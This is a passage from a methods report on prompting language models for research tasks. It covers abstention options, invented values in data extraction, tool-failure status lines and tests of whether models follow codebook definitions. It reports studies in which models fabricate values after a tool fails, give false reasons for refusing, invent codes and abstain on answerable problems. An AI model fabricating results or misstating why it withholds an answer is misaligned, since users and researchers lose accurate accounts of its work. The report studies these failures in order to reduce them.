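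MDAgents combines roles with extra models and a discussion, so its poor result doesn't show what a one-line role would do. The Chinese study doesn't isolate the effect of a role either, because all five of its prompts open with "You are a fact-checking assistant." Even with that role, the models gave more incorrect answers in all six settings after the user stated a wrong opinion. For Qwen with reasoning, the share of incorrect answers rose from 29.3% to 41.4%. Neither study gives a researcher much reason to rely on a role to prevent errors.

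The evidence on requests for brevity is better. Le Jeune and colleagues compared neutral system prompts, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", with concise ones, such as "Answer the question briefly", using several wordings of each. Some of the questions came from satirical articles, such as one about which country would send elite units to secure French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won the elections. Three other models judged the answers by majority vote. The concise prompts made models worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%, and the effect was significant in 11 of the 17 models.

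Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that short answers leave out the nuance or justification needed to reject a false claim. "Italy" is a brief answer to the question about elite units, but it takes at least a sentence to explain that the story is a joke. The same problem can occur in data extraction when the prompt asks for a software name in one or two words. If the prompt allows a short answer such as "not reported", declining takes no more words than inventing a name.

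A request for brevity also affects some models more than others. *Phare* dates from 2025, and its figures may not hold for newer models. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same instruction shortened large models' answers by 60%, from a median of 197 tokens to 78, but small models' by only 15%. The paper also reports that brevity can change which models perform best. A researcher who picks a model based on long answers and then asks for short ones should therefore compare the models again.

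"Use only the supplied text" combines two kinds of guidance, since the researcher adds a document and forbids the model to go beyond it. Adding the information can help a great deal. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) compared answers about the weather with real alerts from the US National Weather Service. Without the alerts in the prompt, 26 of 69 answers were falsely reassuring about places under an alert. With the alerts and an otherwise neutral prompt, none were, so a stricter instruction could not have reduced false reassurance any further.

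The weather study also included 32 cases with no alert, to check for false alarms. In another condition, the model responded to all 69 alert cases by asking what the user was preparing for. False reassurance was 0% there too, but the paper treats this result as a non-answer and leaves it out of the comparison.

The effect of telling a model to use only its source is harder to evaluate, because the instruction usually comes with the source. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital monitoring system that uses both. The prompt supplies every number the model may need and tells it to add nothing else. A separate program then rejects any text containing a number that it can't trace to the prompt. According to the paper, this "bounds fabrication but not misinterpretation". For example, a summary that called a fall in blood oxygen an improvement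 would pass the check as long as its numbers matched. The paper describes a design and doesn't measure the effect of the instruction. To measure it, a researcher would have to compare outputs with and without the instruction, keeping the source in the prompt both times.

### When a warning has something to act on

Warnings work best when the prompt contains a specific claim that the model has some reason to doubt, such as that the made-up Casper-Lew Syndrome exists, or a user's wrong answer to a factual question. They work less well when the model can't recognise that the claim is false.

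*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models programming requests, many of which involved things that don't exist. How often the models recognized the problem varied widely. They went along with 94% of prompts that named a nonexistent package from npm, a public collection of JavaScript code, but only 14% of prompts that misspelled a real package's name. For nonexistent parts of the programming language Java, the figure was 33%. Larger models went along with only 15% of the Java prompts, but still accepted the invented npm packages on 87% of prompts.

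A misspelled name probably stands out because it closely resembles one the model has seen many times. Anyone can publish an npm package under a new name, so an invented name looks much like a real one. These figures compare types of request, so they don't show how much a warning would lower the 94%. But a warning that "some packages may not exist" wouldn't identify which ones, and the model might treat real packages as doubtful too. Looking up the name in the npm registry would show whether the package exists. It would also be safer than waiting for the code to fail, since 43% of the hallucinations in the study would have compiled and run, with a false statement as the only sign of the error.

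A general warning is even less likely to help when nothing in the prompt is false. If a researcher asks for a person's birthday and the model never learned it, the question contains no error to notice, so the warning can at most get the model to decline. Telling a model to be careful when it labels a headphone review also doesn't help it decide whether "okay" battery life and "cheap" ear pads make the review Neutral or Negative, because that depends on how the researcher defines the categories.

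Some research questions contain a false premise that is easy to overlook. "Which statistical software did the article use?" assumes that the article used some, which was false for the two reviews in Forero and Nieminen's pilot test. "Do not invent facts" does not correct this assumption. A more specific instruction would be "Some of these articles used no statistical software. Check whether this one did before naming any." This is closer to the warning that worked for Omar and colleagues, because it specifies what might be wrong. The *Cancer-Myth* results suggest that it could also lead the model to overlook software that an article does name, so a researcher should test it on articles that name software and articles that don't before using it on the full dataset.

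## What changes when the model may answer "I don't know"?

If a prompt asks for a birthday that the model never learned and allows only a date as an answer, the model can comply only by inventing one. Allowing the model to answer "I don't know" gives it an alternative. That answer is also more useful to a researcher than a wrong answer in the correct format, because the researcher can look the item up by hand or treat it as missing data.

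Ordinary users may prefer a guess to a refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 responses. They were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. Hallucinated answers came in between, even though participants rated them less accurate than correct ones. Developers who train models on such ratings would reward guessing, so researchers shouldn't assume that a model will abstain unless they ask it to. A model that is asked to abstain when unsure may also abstain on items it would have answered correctly.

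### Unanswerable questions and reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 prompts from 20 datasets, with both answerable and unanswerable questions. An unanswerable question may have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. It may also be unclear or leave out a necessary detail. For example, nobody can work out a dog's dose from "5mg/kg" without knowing the dog's weight.

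The researchers made unanswerable maths and science questions by copying test questions that begin with background information and deleting the background from the copies. The originals measure accuracy, and the copies measure whether the model abstains when information is missing. Another dataset, which resembles an extraction task, asks questions about full computer science papers, including some that the papers don't answer. The main measure is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. A second model judged which responses counted as abstentions, and its judgments matched those of human annotators 88% of the time.

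| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (Qwen2.5 with reasoning training) | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Llama 3.3 with reasoning training) | 81% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 (a reasoning model) | 80% | 66% |

Reasoning training teaches a model to write out a long series of steps before it answers. It raised accuracy in both matched pairs but lowered abstention recall by 28 and 20 percentage points. The average drop is 24 percentage points, which Kirichenko and colleagues report as 24%. OpenAI's o1 abstained almost as often as GPT-4o, so the size of the problem varies among reasoning models.

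One of the altered questions asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is three metres above the ground, without giving the ladder's length or any other speed. s1.1 wrote in its reasoning that the length was missing. It then tried several lengths to see which would produce one of the four answer options, and chose B. None of the options was "cannot tell", so the model would have had to depart from the multiple-choice format to abstain. More reasoning improved s1.1's accuracy, but its abstention recall stayed the same or got worse.

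Newer studies had similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from six families. The prompt included a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to abstain if so. The reasoning models were still worse at abstaining than at answering, while their non-reasoning counterparts were better at abstaining. On unanswerable questions, the reasoning models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing, but they kept reasoning. Training them to stop at that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%.

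*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on instructions for robots, each paired with an image. The models abstained on 41.3% of instructions that referred to a missing object, but on only 2.6% of those that could refer to more than one object. Within the GPT 5.4 family, higher reasoning levels reduced abstention. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026, but both are reasons to test how a model's reasoning setting affects abstention before assuming that more reasoning makes it more cautious.

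Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt that tells the model to answer "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient, and to choose from a list of options only if the question is well specified. With this prompt, both standard and reasoning models abstained on more of the questions where they should have (higher recall), with little loss of precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. The researchers doubt that the prompt improves how models reason about uncertainty.

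### Adding "Unknown" to true/false questions

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines the opposite error, abstaining on questions that have an answer. The current version tests DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on two sets of 500 logic problems. Each problem gives some facts and a conclusion. Half of the conclusions are true and half are false, so "Unknown" is never correct.

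When the models could answer only "True" or "False", they answered 79.4% of problems correctly on average. With "Unknown" as a third option, accuracy fell by 19.8 points to about 59.5%, and the models chose "Unknown" on 34.5% of problems. The worst case was GPT-5.4-nano on the harder set, where accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2%. Ling and colleagues call this effect "Abstention Inflation".

They then varied the prompt to find the cause. Labelling the answers A, B and C and moving "Unknown" to first or second place each made little difference. Replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" had no significant effect. Even replacing it with the random words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty". The researchers conclude that an extra option triggers the abstentions,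 whatever it is called.

The prompts printed in the paper suggest another explanation. When the researchers added "Unknown", they also changed the instruction from asking whether the conclusion was "true or false" to "true, false, or undetermined". The random-word prompts kept that instruction, so a model choosing between True, False and Cerulean could have treated "Cerulean" as meaning "undetermined". The experiment shows that the label hardly matters once the prompt has described a third outcome, but it doesn't show that a meaningless option would have the same effect on its own.

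Next, the researchers repeated the problems on which the models had chosen "Unknown", this time without that option. The models got about 66% right. Guessing between True and False would give 50%, so if a model either knows the answer or guesses, the share it knows is 2 × 0.66 − 1, or about 32%. The researchers also make this calculation. In the follow-up prompt, they told the models to pay more attention and that the problem could be solved by reasoning, which may have helped. The models could solve at least some of the problems they had abstained on, but fewer than 66%.

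The option also cut wrong answers from about 20.6% of all responses to about 6%. Correct answers fell by 19.8 percentage points and wrong ones by 14.6, so roughly 42% of the answers the models gave up would have been wrong, twice the error rate without the option. Among the answers they still gave, accuracy rose from 79% to 91%. Under the penalty rule from earlier, the drop in errors outweighs the lost correct answers once the penalty for an error is more than about 1.4 times the credit for a correct answer.

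Ling and colleagues also tested 300 undecidable problems from each source, and the models chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of them. The table combines this figure with the results above to estimate how the models would answer 1,000 problems, depending on how many are undecidable. In the table, "False" means that a model answered True or False and was wrong.

| Undecidable problems | Correct, no option | False, no option | Correct, with "Unknown" | False, with "Unknown" | Solvable but marked "Unknown" |
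|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 794 | 206 | 595 | 60 | 345 |
| 100 | 715 | 285 | 621 | 69 | 310 |
| 200 | 635 | 365 | 646 | 78 | 276 |
| 500 | 397 | 603 | 723 | 105 | 172 |

Allowing the answer "Unknown" reduces false answers in every row, but it raises accuracy only when at least about a fifth of the problems are undecidable. The headline drop of 19.8 points is for a dataset with no undecidable problems.

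The same option lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on four-choice questions about science, medicine, logic and general knowledge. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the contrast, because the models chose "Unknown" at most 7.4% of the time even on the hardest of these datasets, where accuracy without the option was 51% to 73%. The instruction may be part of the reason. For the four-choice questions, the researchers added "Unknown" to the list without changing the instruction, so nothing else in the prompt suggested that a question might have no answer.

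Running the prompt several times is unlikely to recover the lost answers. The models answered "Unknown" in all three repeat runs on 66.1% of the problems where they had given that answer before. Their explanations for abstaining are also unreliable. When the researchers asked whether a problem was too difficult or impossible to answer, the models answered "impossible" at least 94.6% of the time, though every problem had an answer.

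The effect largely disappeared in the larger Gemma models tested, which have 26 and 31 billion parameters. The researchers used versions of the three commercial models that a partner company hosted on its own hardware, and they say these versions perform very differently from the public ones. The exact percentages in the main results may therefore not apply to the models that other researchers can buy.

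### Naming a failure that the model can check

Models can also get information by calling tools, such as a program that looks up a record in a database. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what a model reports when the tool returns nothing usable. They wrote 1,024 requests for exact values, such as a bank account balance, from fictional internal systems. The model had to call the tool, which never returned a usable result. The main analysis covers the 688 requests for values that the tool was supposed to provide.

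A failure is "signalled" if the tool reports an error. It is "unsignalled" if the tool reports success but the value is missing or unusable. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash responded dishonestly to each type of failure when the prompt told it to base its answer on the tool's result.

| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| A placeholder such as "[REDACTED]" | ok | 45.3% |
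| Corrupted text such as "#Zx!!" | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the requested field | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A result cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0% |
| A timeout | error | 0% |

The researchers sorted responses into four groups. In an honest report, the model withholds the balance and says the service returned an unreadable value. In an unfaithful refusal, it also withholds the balance but gives a false reason, such as lacking permission to access accounts. A hedged response gives a value with a warning that it may be wrong. A fabrication gives a value, such as $4,182.30, without a warning.

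Nearly all of the dishonest responses were fabrications, and the rest were unfaithful refusals. Sethi and colleagues use "fabrication" more broadly than this report does. They include responses that repeat "#Zx!!" as if it were the balance, and a program or an attentive reader would notice many of these. The rates therefore overstate how often the model invented a plausible value.

Overall, 14.10% of responses were dishonest. The researchers then instructed the model to begin every answer with either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", and to choose FAILED if the tool hadn't returned a usable value. They included examples in the prompt, such as an error, an empty result, a redacted placeholder or unreadable text. The share of dishonest responses fell to 0.87%. Of the 688 items, 92 improved and one got worse.

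Telling the model to verify the result, without naming a failure state, was less effective. When this instruction replaced the one to rely on the tool, 4.51% of responses were still dishonest, and when the researchers used both instructions, 6.54% were. The researchers conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering. The list of examples may also have helped, since it closely matches the failures in the test.

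The status line also reduced the dishonest share with prompts from three existing frameworks for building AI agents, but less completely. On the half of the domains that the researchers reserved for the final test, the share fell from 28.29% to 6.09% for CrewAI, from 13.41% to 3.56% for LlamaIndex, and from 12.06% to 5.81% for smolagents.

A program can read the line without interpreting the rest of the response. When the model wrote FAILED, the response was an honest report more than 99% of the time. When the model left out the line, it fabricated an answer in 46% to 49% of cases, so a missing line is a warning sign.

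### Why the two options had different effects

The model can often confirm that a tool has failed by looking at the result, for example when the balance field contains "[REDACTED]" instead of a number. "Unknown" in a logic problem is much harder to confirm, because the model would have to show that no combination of the facts proves or disproves the conclusion. A model that stops searching too early gives the same answer as one that has searched thoroughly and found nothing.

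For example, on one logic problem without the "Unknown" option, GPT-5.4-nano combined five facts to prove the conclusion "Kendra is presidential". With "Unknown" available, it wrote that no fact directly stated one of the intermediate steps and abstained, although it could have derived that step as it had before. Models also chose "Unknown" more often on problems that needed more steps, as one would expect if they sometimes stop searching too soon.

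"Unknown" also covers both questions that have no answer and questions that the model can't answer reliably. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) finds that models need different internal signals to detect each kind. This held in five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and for real user questions with false premises. FAILED covers only the first kind, because it describes the tool's result rather than the model's ability.

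The position of the status line may matter too. Once the model has written FAILED, it is less likely to invent a balance. "Unknown", by contrast, is an alternative to "True" and "False" as the answer itself. Sethi and colleagues didn't test putting the status line after the answer, so it is unclear how much its position matters.

The two experiments also measured opposite errors. Every problem in the main true/false test had an answer, so abstaining could only lower accuracy. In the tool test, all the results were unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. The tool test therefore can't show how often the status line would make a model reject a good result. It seems reasonable to expect fewer false alarms from a condition the model can check, but confirming this would require testing the same status line on a mix of usable and unusable results.

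### "Not reported" fields in data extraction

An extraction prompt can define "not reported" in terms the model can check against the document. When Shah-Mohammadi and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract sensor details from articles, they told it to return "N/A" for any missing information. For the sensors it identified, it still filled in an average of 3.54% of the 38 fields (slightly more than one field per sensor) with values the article didn't report.

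That average divides the invented values by all fields, including those with a value in the article. The articles reported only about 8 of the 38 details for a typical sensor. GPT-4o therefore invented values for about 4.5% of the roughly 30 absent details. If it also extracted all 8 reported details correctly, about one in seven values in the finished dataset would be invented. A low rate per field can still produce a large share of false values when most fields should be empty.

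These estimates are rough, partly because the paper's figures don't fully agree. For four sensors, it reports a hallucination rate of 10.53%, which means four invented values in 38 fields for each, but an accuracy of 97%, which allows only one error. The study also had no comparison run without the "N/A" instruction, so it can't show how many invented values the instruction prevented.

"N/A" can mean that the article doesn't mention the battery, that the sensor doesn't have one, or that the program that converted the PDF to text lost the table describing it. The researcher can give each case its own value, such as "not mentioned", "not applicable" and "text missing or unreadable". The last value would have been useful in Forero and Nieminen's pilot test, where it was unclear whether the chatbots had opened the articles.

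The prompt also has to specify whether an inferred value counts as reported. In the sensor study, GPT-4o sometimes inferred values that the articles didn't state, and the experts accepted some of them after discussion. If an article describes participants wearing a device on their wrists, "wearable: yes" is a sound inference, but "battery type: lithium" is a guess, even if most such devices have lithium batteries. A rule such as "Enter a value only if a passage states it or makes it certain" allows the first value and excludes the second.

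For the software question, a field before the name could serve as the status line: "Does the article name statistical software that its authors used for their own analysis? Answer YES, NO or TEXT MISSING." The model fills in the name only after YES. This wording also excludes software mentioned only in descriptions of other people's work. No study here has tested this exact design, and it needs a trial on articles of each kind. If software enforces the answer format, the schema must also allow an empty name field.

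The approach is less suitable when abstaining depends on judgement. The label "unclear" for a customer review is closer to "Unknown" in the logic problems, and so is a vaguely defined "other" category in a codebook. The model can't look up whether a review is too ambiguous to label, so it may choose "unclear" for reviews that are merely difficult.

A fixed wording for abstentions also makes them easier to count. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained to mark every abstention with the same "I don't know", so that a program can find them by matching the text. Kirichenko and colleagues needed a second model to recognize abstentions phrased in different ways, and that model made mistakes. Researchers can request a fixed phrase in the prompt without training the model, though the model may not always use it.

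### Setting how often the model abstains

A researcher who wants to allow only some guesses can, for instance, tell the model to answer only if it is at least 80% confident. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested such thresholds on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen. They used 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers, and first measured each model's confidence without letting it abstain.

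The researchers then added a fifth option for abstaining and warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. The models tended to abstain on the questions where their confidence had been low. How often they abstained varied, and Llama 3.1 70B did so on only 4% of questions, so the researchers left it out of the analysis.

In the final test, the prompt told the models to choose an answer, rate their confidence in it, and give the answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold. The researchers varied the threshold and found that the models used their confidence to decide when to abstain.

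A stated threshold of 80% doesn't guarantee that 80% of the answers will be correct. Kumaran and colleagues had to adjust the models' probabilities using another 1,000 questions with known answers to make them match the models' actual accuracy. The confidence models stated in words was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, although it still helped predict when each model would abstain. A researcher can still tune the threshold by trying several values on items with reference labels and recording the coverage and error rate at each.

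Methods that act on the model itself can change abstention more directly. Kumaran and colleagues modified Gemma's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Shifting them towards a pattern associated with high confidence made the model abstain less, and the opposite shift made it abstain more. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) used a similar technique on two small models. The technique worked best for mathematical reasoning and for questions that didn't match the accompanying image, and was less effective when the correct answer was missing from a list of options or when the model had to combine evidence from several passages. These methods require access to the model's internals, which most commercial developers don't provide.

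Training a model to abstain doesn't necessarily make it easy to adjust how often it abstains. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares trained abstention with a simpler method, in which the model always answers and a separate program discards low-confidence answers. With one training method, TruthRL, the model answered almost the same share of questions even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. The paper also cites evidence that it is difficult to change a trained model's answer rate through the prompt. With a separate program, the researcher only has to change the confidence cut-off.

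To compare the methods fairly, Zhang and colleagues adjusted them to the same coverage c and broke down the error rate among the remaining answers:

error rate = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the error rate when the model answers every question. G_ans is the net number of answers that the method corrects, divided by the number of questions answered, and G_dis is the share of abstentions that replace a wrong answer. In the true/false experiment, r₀ was about 0.206 and c about 0.655. If the other answers stayed the same, G_ans was zero and G_dis was about 0.42, which gives an error rate of 9%. If the models had abstained at random, G_dis would have equalled r₀ and the error rate would have stayed at 20.6%. An abstention option is therefore worth having only if it removes wrong answers at a higher rate than random abstention would.

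TruthRL's G_dis averaged 84.3% across three models and three sets of factual questions. Semantic entropy, which generates several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 84.6% without retraining. TruthRL still had fewer errors at the same coverage because the training had also made its answers more accurate. When the researchers trained a model only for accuracy and then discarded low-confidence answers, the average error rate was 1.5 to 9.4 points lower than with the three abstention training methods they tested. They measured confidence from the model's internal activations.

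Researchers who can use a model only through its prompts can still apply the idea behind semantic entropy by running each item several times and keeping an answer only if enough runs agree, for example four out of five. Raising the required agreement lowers coverage, and the model doesn't have to interpret a percentage in the prompt. The repeated runs cost more, and they can't catch a false answer that the model gives every time.

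## Does a category list make the model code text as the researcher means?

A category list can keep a model from using labels that are not on the list, such as "Mixed" for a review. It does not necessarily make the model apply the researcher's definitions, such as a rule that a review with one good point and one bad point counts as Neutral.

In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, a codebook with twelve categories for news reports of political violence in Pakistan and read 24 of its answers. All 24 followed the instructions about permitted labels, but half contained a mistake in reading or reasoning. With a codebook of 142 categories for sentences from party manifestos, the model broke the instructions in 45% of 62 sampled answers, for instance by returning several labels or inventing one.

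Definitions matter because researchers use the same word for different things. In the *Political Analysis* version of their paper, Halterman and Keith (2025) give the example of "protest". The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records demonstrations in the United States, does not count labour strikes as protests, while CAMEO, a coding scheme for political events, does. A model that does not use each project's definition would label a strike the same way for both, so one project would get the wrong data.

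### Codes that don't exist and codes that don't apply

German hospitals bill for operations using codes from an official catalogue. In *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 assign these codes to 100 reports of operations on meningiomas, tumours in the membranes around the brain. They repeated the task with different supporting files.

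| Files supplied with each report | Reports coded correctly | Mistakes | Hallucinated codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 132 | 105 |
| The official catalogue (662 pages) | 44 | 78 | 51 |
| Rules for using the most common codes | 79 | 21 | 8 |
| Phrases from 50 other reports, with their codes | 70 | 35 | 2 |
| All of these | 86 | 14 | 6 |

The last column combines codes that don't exist with real codes that GPT-5 applied to the wrong content. Across the five conditions, GPT-5 produced 94 nonexistent codes and 78 misapplied ones, an average of 18.8 and 15.6 per 100 reports. A program that compares each code with the catalogue would catch all the nonexistent codes but none of the misapplied ones. The misapplied codes were also spread more widely, appearing in 13% of outputs on average, compared with 6.2% for nonexistent codes.

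Supplying the catalogue halved the hallucinations but left the number of correctly coded reports at 44. The catalogue shows which codes exist, but Lehmann and colleagues suggest that it gives too little guidance on interpreting them. Its length may also have been a problem. The rules, which state when to use a code and when not to, raised the number of correctly coded reports to 79.

The sample phrases led to the fewest hallucinations but more mistakes overall than the rules. Some of the mistakes that weren't hallucinations were omissions, such as a missing code for monitoring nerve function during surgery, which a catalogue check would not catch. A researcher who compared the two files only by hallucinations would choose the phrases, although the rules produced nine more correct reports, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.188). All the reports came from one hospital and concerned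 one type of operation, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

### Precision, recall and F1

Overall accuracy can hide a category that the model handles badly. Researchers therefore often score each category separately, using two measures:

precision = correct uses of the label / all the model's uses of the label

recall = correct uses of the label / all texts to which coders gave the label

Suppose coders label 20 of 100 reviews Neutral. The model labels 25 reviews Neutral, and 15 of those are among the coders' 20. Its precision is 15/25, or 60%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. F1 combines the two:

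F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 0.67. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model can't get a high score by giving every review the same label. If the model labelled all 100 reviews Neutral, recall would be 100% but precision only 20%, and F1 would fall to 0.33. If it never used Neutral but got every other review right, its accuracy would be 80% and its F1 for Neutral would be zero.

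Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Weighted F1 gives common categories more weight.

### Testing whether the model uses the definitions

A high F1 doesn't prove that the model used the codebook, because it may get most texts right from the category names alone. Halterman and Keith devised seven tests that change the input and check whether the model responds as it should.

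| Test | What the researcher does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Legal labels | Compares the answers with the list | Every answer is on the list |
| Definition recovery | Submits a definition from the codebook as the text to code | The model returns the label for that definition |
| Example recovery | Submits the codebook's own examples | The model returns the labels in the codebook |
| Category order | Reverses or shuffles the categories | The answers stay the same |
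| Exclusion rule | Adds an arbitrary exception to the codebook and a matching phrase to the text | The model rejects the category only when both are present |
| Generic labels | Replaces the category names with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on | The model still finds the right definition |
| Swapped labels | Gives each definition the name of another category | The model follows the definition, not the name |

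The first four tests need no reference labels, so a researcher can run them before paying coders. For the exclusion test, Halterman and Keith added a note to the codebook that a category "does not apply if the document discusses an elephant", and the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the texts. They ran all four combinations of original and altered codebook and text. A model will fail when both are altered if it doesn't apply the note, and when only the text is altered if its output changes at any mention of elephants.

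The 2024 results are dated, since the models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters. Three of the four did well on the first three tests, but all were sensitive to the order of the categories. Halterman and Keith tested two models further. Both did poorly on the exclusion test, and worse with generic or swapped labels than with the original ones. Mistral-7B even scored higher when the researchers removed the definitions from the codebook and left only the category names. In another case, the model labelled a sentence about education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook entry read, "This category excludes education." Halterman and Keith expected newer models to surpass these results soon, but thought the tests would remain useful.

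*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) adapts three of the tests for a harder task. The model reads a news report and chooses one of 15 categories for what one party did to another. If an activist announces a hunger strike against the security forces, the right label is THREATEN. If the activist stages it, the label is PROTEST, and if the activist ends it after negotiations, the label is YIELD. All three reports contain the words "hunger strike", so the model can't rely on keywords.

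Given only the category names, four open models had an average macro-F1 of 0.457. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and examples and rules for easily confused categories raised it to 0.633. The same additions did little to help the models tell cooperation from conflict, where macro-F1 rose from 0.893 to 0.914. The names "cooperation" and "conflict" already convey most of what the model needs, but the name YIELD doesn't suggest that the category includes the end of a hunger strike.

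He and colleagues then reversed the order of the entries in the fullest codebook. This changed 21.2% of the answers on 312 texts, although accuracy was almost the same (61.9% before, 62.5% after). The models always chose the most probable token, so random selection doesn't explain the changes.

When He and colleagues swapped the labels, F1 fell to between 0.064 and 0.191, depending on the type of prompt. However, the instructions and definitions in their prompts still contained some of the original names, so the models received contradictory guidance. The generic-label test had a similar flaw, but its results are more encouraging. With generic labels, the fullest codebook scored 0.519, while a prompt with labelled examples and no definitions scored 0.152. The models could evidently make good use of the definitions when the category names were uninformative.

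Failing the swapped-label test isn't always a practical problem, since no researcher would label riots "assassinations". It matters more when a project gives an ordinary word an unusual meaning. He and colleagues tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so a researcher using a stronger model should repeat the tests rather than assume it will fail or pass. Reversing the categories takes one extra run.

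### How far a definition can move a model

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested nine models, some of them much larger, on toxic and hateful comments. Each of the five main datasets defines toxicity or hate differently. Adding a dataset's own definition to a prompt that had only named the task raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%.

Across the prompts with definitions or examples, the models corrected 34.8% of the answers they had got wrong without them, and 20.8% of the wrong answers in which they had stated more than 90% confidence. About a fifth of the original answers were wrong, so the prompts corrected roughly 7% of all answers. Average accuracy rose by less than 2 points, so the prompts must also have changed about 5% of all answers from right to wrong. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, which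 a prompt should not make a model reproduce.

Casanova and colleagues also replaced the right definition with one from another dataset. Narrow definitions, which require an attack on someone's race, religion or similar identity, made the models apply the label too rarely, by 7 to 12 percentage points, while broad ones made them apply it too often, by 9 to 13 points. A definition seems to change how readily a model applies a label, but it is less reliable at correcting a particular answer the model is confident about.

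The models' average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition they received. This is unsurprising, because a model can't detect that the researcher has pasted in the wrong definition. High confidence is therefore no evidence that the definition suits the study. One wrong definition produced slightly higher accuracy than the right one (82.6% against 82.0%), perhaps because the original coders hadn't followed their own definition closely.

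A quick check is to ask the model to define a category before giving it the researcher's definition. Casanova and colleagues asked questions such as "In your own words, what makes content toxic?" and measured how similar the answers were to each dataset's definition. Within a dataset, models with more similar answers tended to code more accurately. The correlation was 0.41 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.62), which is too weak for this check to replace a test on labelled texts. But a researcher studying protests could use the same question to see whether the model's definition of a protest includes strikes, and then state in the codebook whether strikes count.

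### Adding more guidance step by step

Human coders often start with a list of category names, then agree on definitions, and later discuss the cases they disagreed on. Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026), in *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, took GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max through similar steps. The models coded 263 comments in which computer science students explained whether a piece of program code had a security flaw. For each comment, the models decided whether each of nine codes applied, such as naming a variable or describing a possible attack.

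Most codes don't apply to most comments, so a model could be right most of the time by always answering "no". Camporese and colleagues therefore used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement with the human coder, and 0 means no better than chance.

| What the prompt contained | Accuracy | Kappa |
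|---|---|---|
| Names of the codes | 78% | 0.37 |
| Definitions and examples added | 79% | 0.42 |
| Other coders' labels for other comments added | 76% | 0.35 |
| Explanations of conflicting examples added | 79% | 0.42 |

Adding definitions to the prompt improved the results slightly, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Adding many more labelled comments then made the results worse, and GPT-5 marked every comment as naming a variable. Adding explanations brought kappa back to 0.42, but part of this recovery may come from an easier test, because at this step the researchers used the comments on which the human coders had disagreed as examples and scored the models only on the rest.

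Changing the model affected kappa more than any of these additions did. With the last prompt, kappa was 0.61 for Qwen3-Max, 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.30 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.26 for GPT-5. Kappa also varied by type of code. For Qwen3-Max, it was 0.85 on whether the student had found no flaw, but 0.41 on whether the answer was unclear.

The study may understate how well the models can code one comment at a time. Each model had to fill in a whole spreadsheet of comments and codes, and the study dropped several others because they couldn't return the right number of rows. The human benchmark, a kappa of 0.97, also overstates human agreement, because reviewers checked a colleague's labels instead of coding the comments independently. Still, the errors that Camporese and colleagues describe look like keyword matching. GPT-5 tended to react to any use of the word "vulnerable", and Qwen3-Max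 mistook general technical terms such as "debug" for parts of the students' code.

### Auditing the codebook

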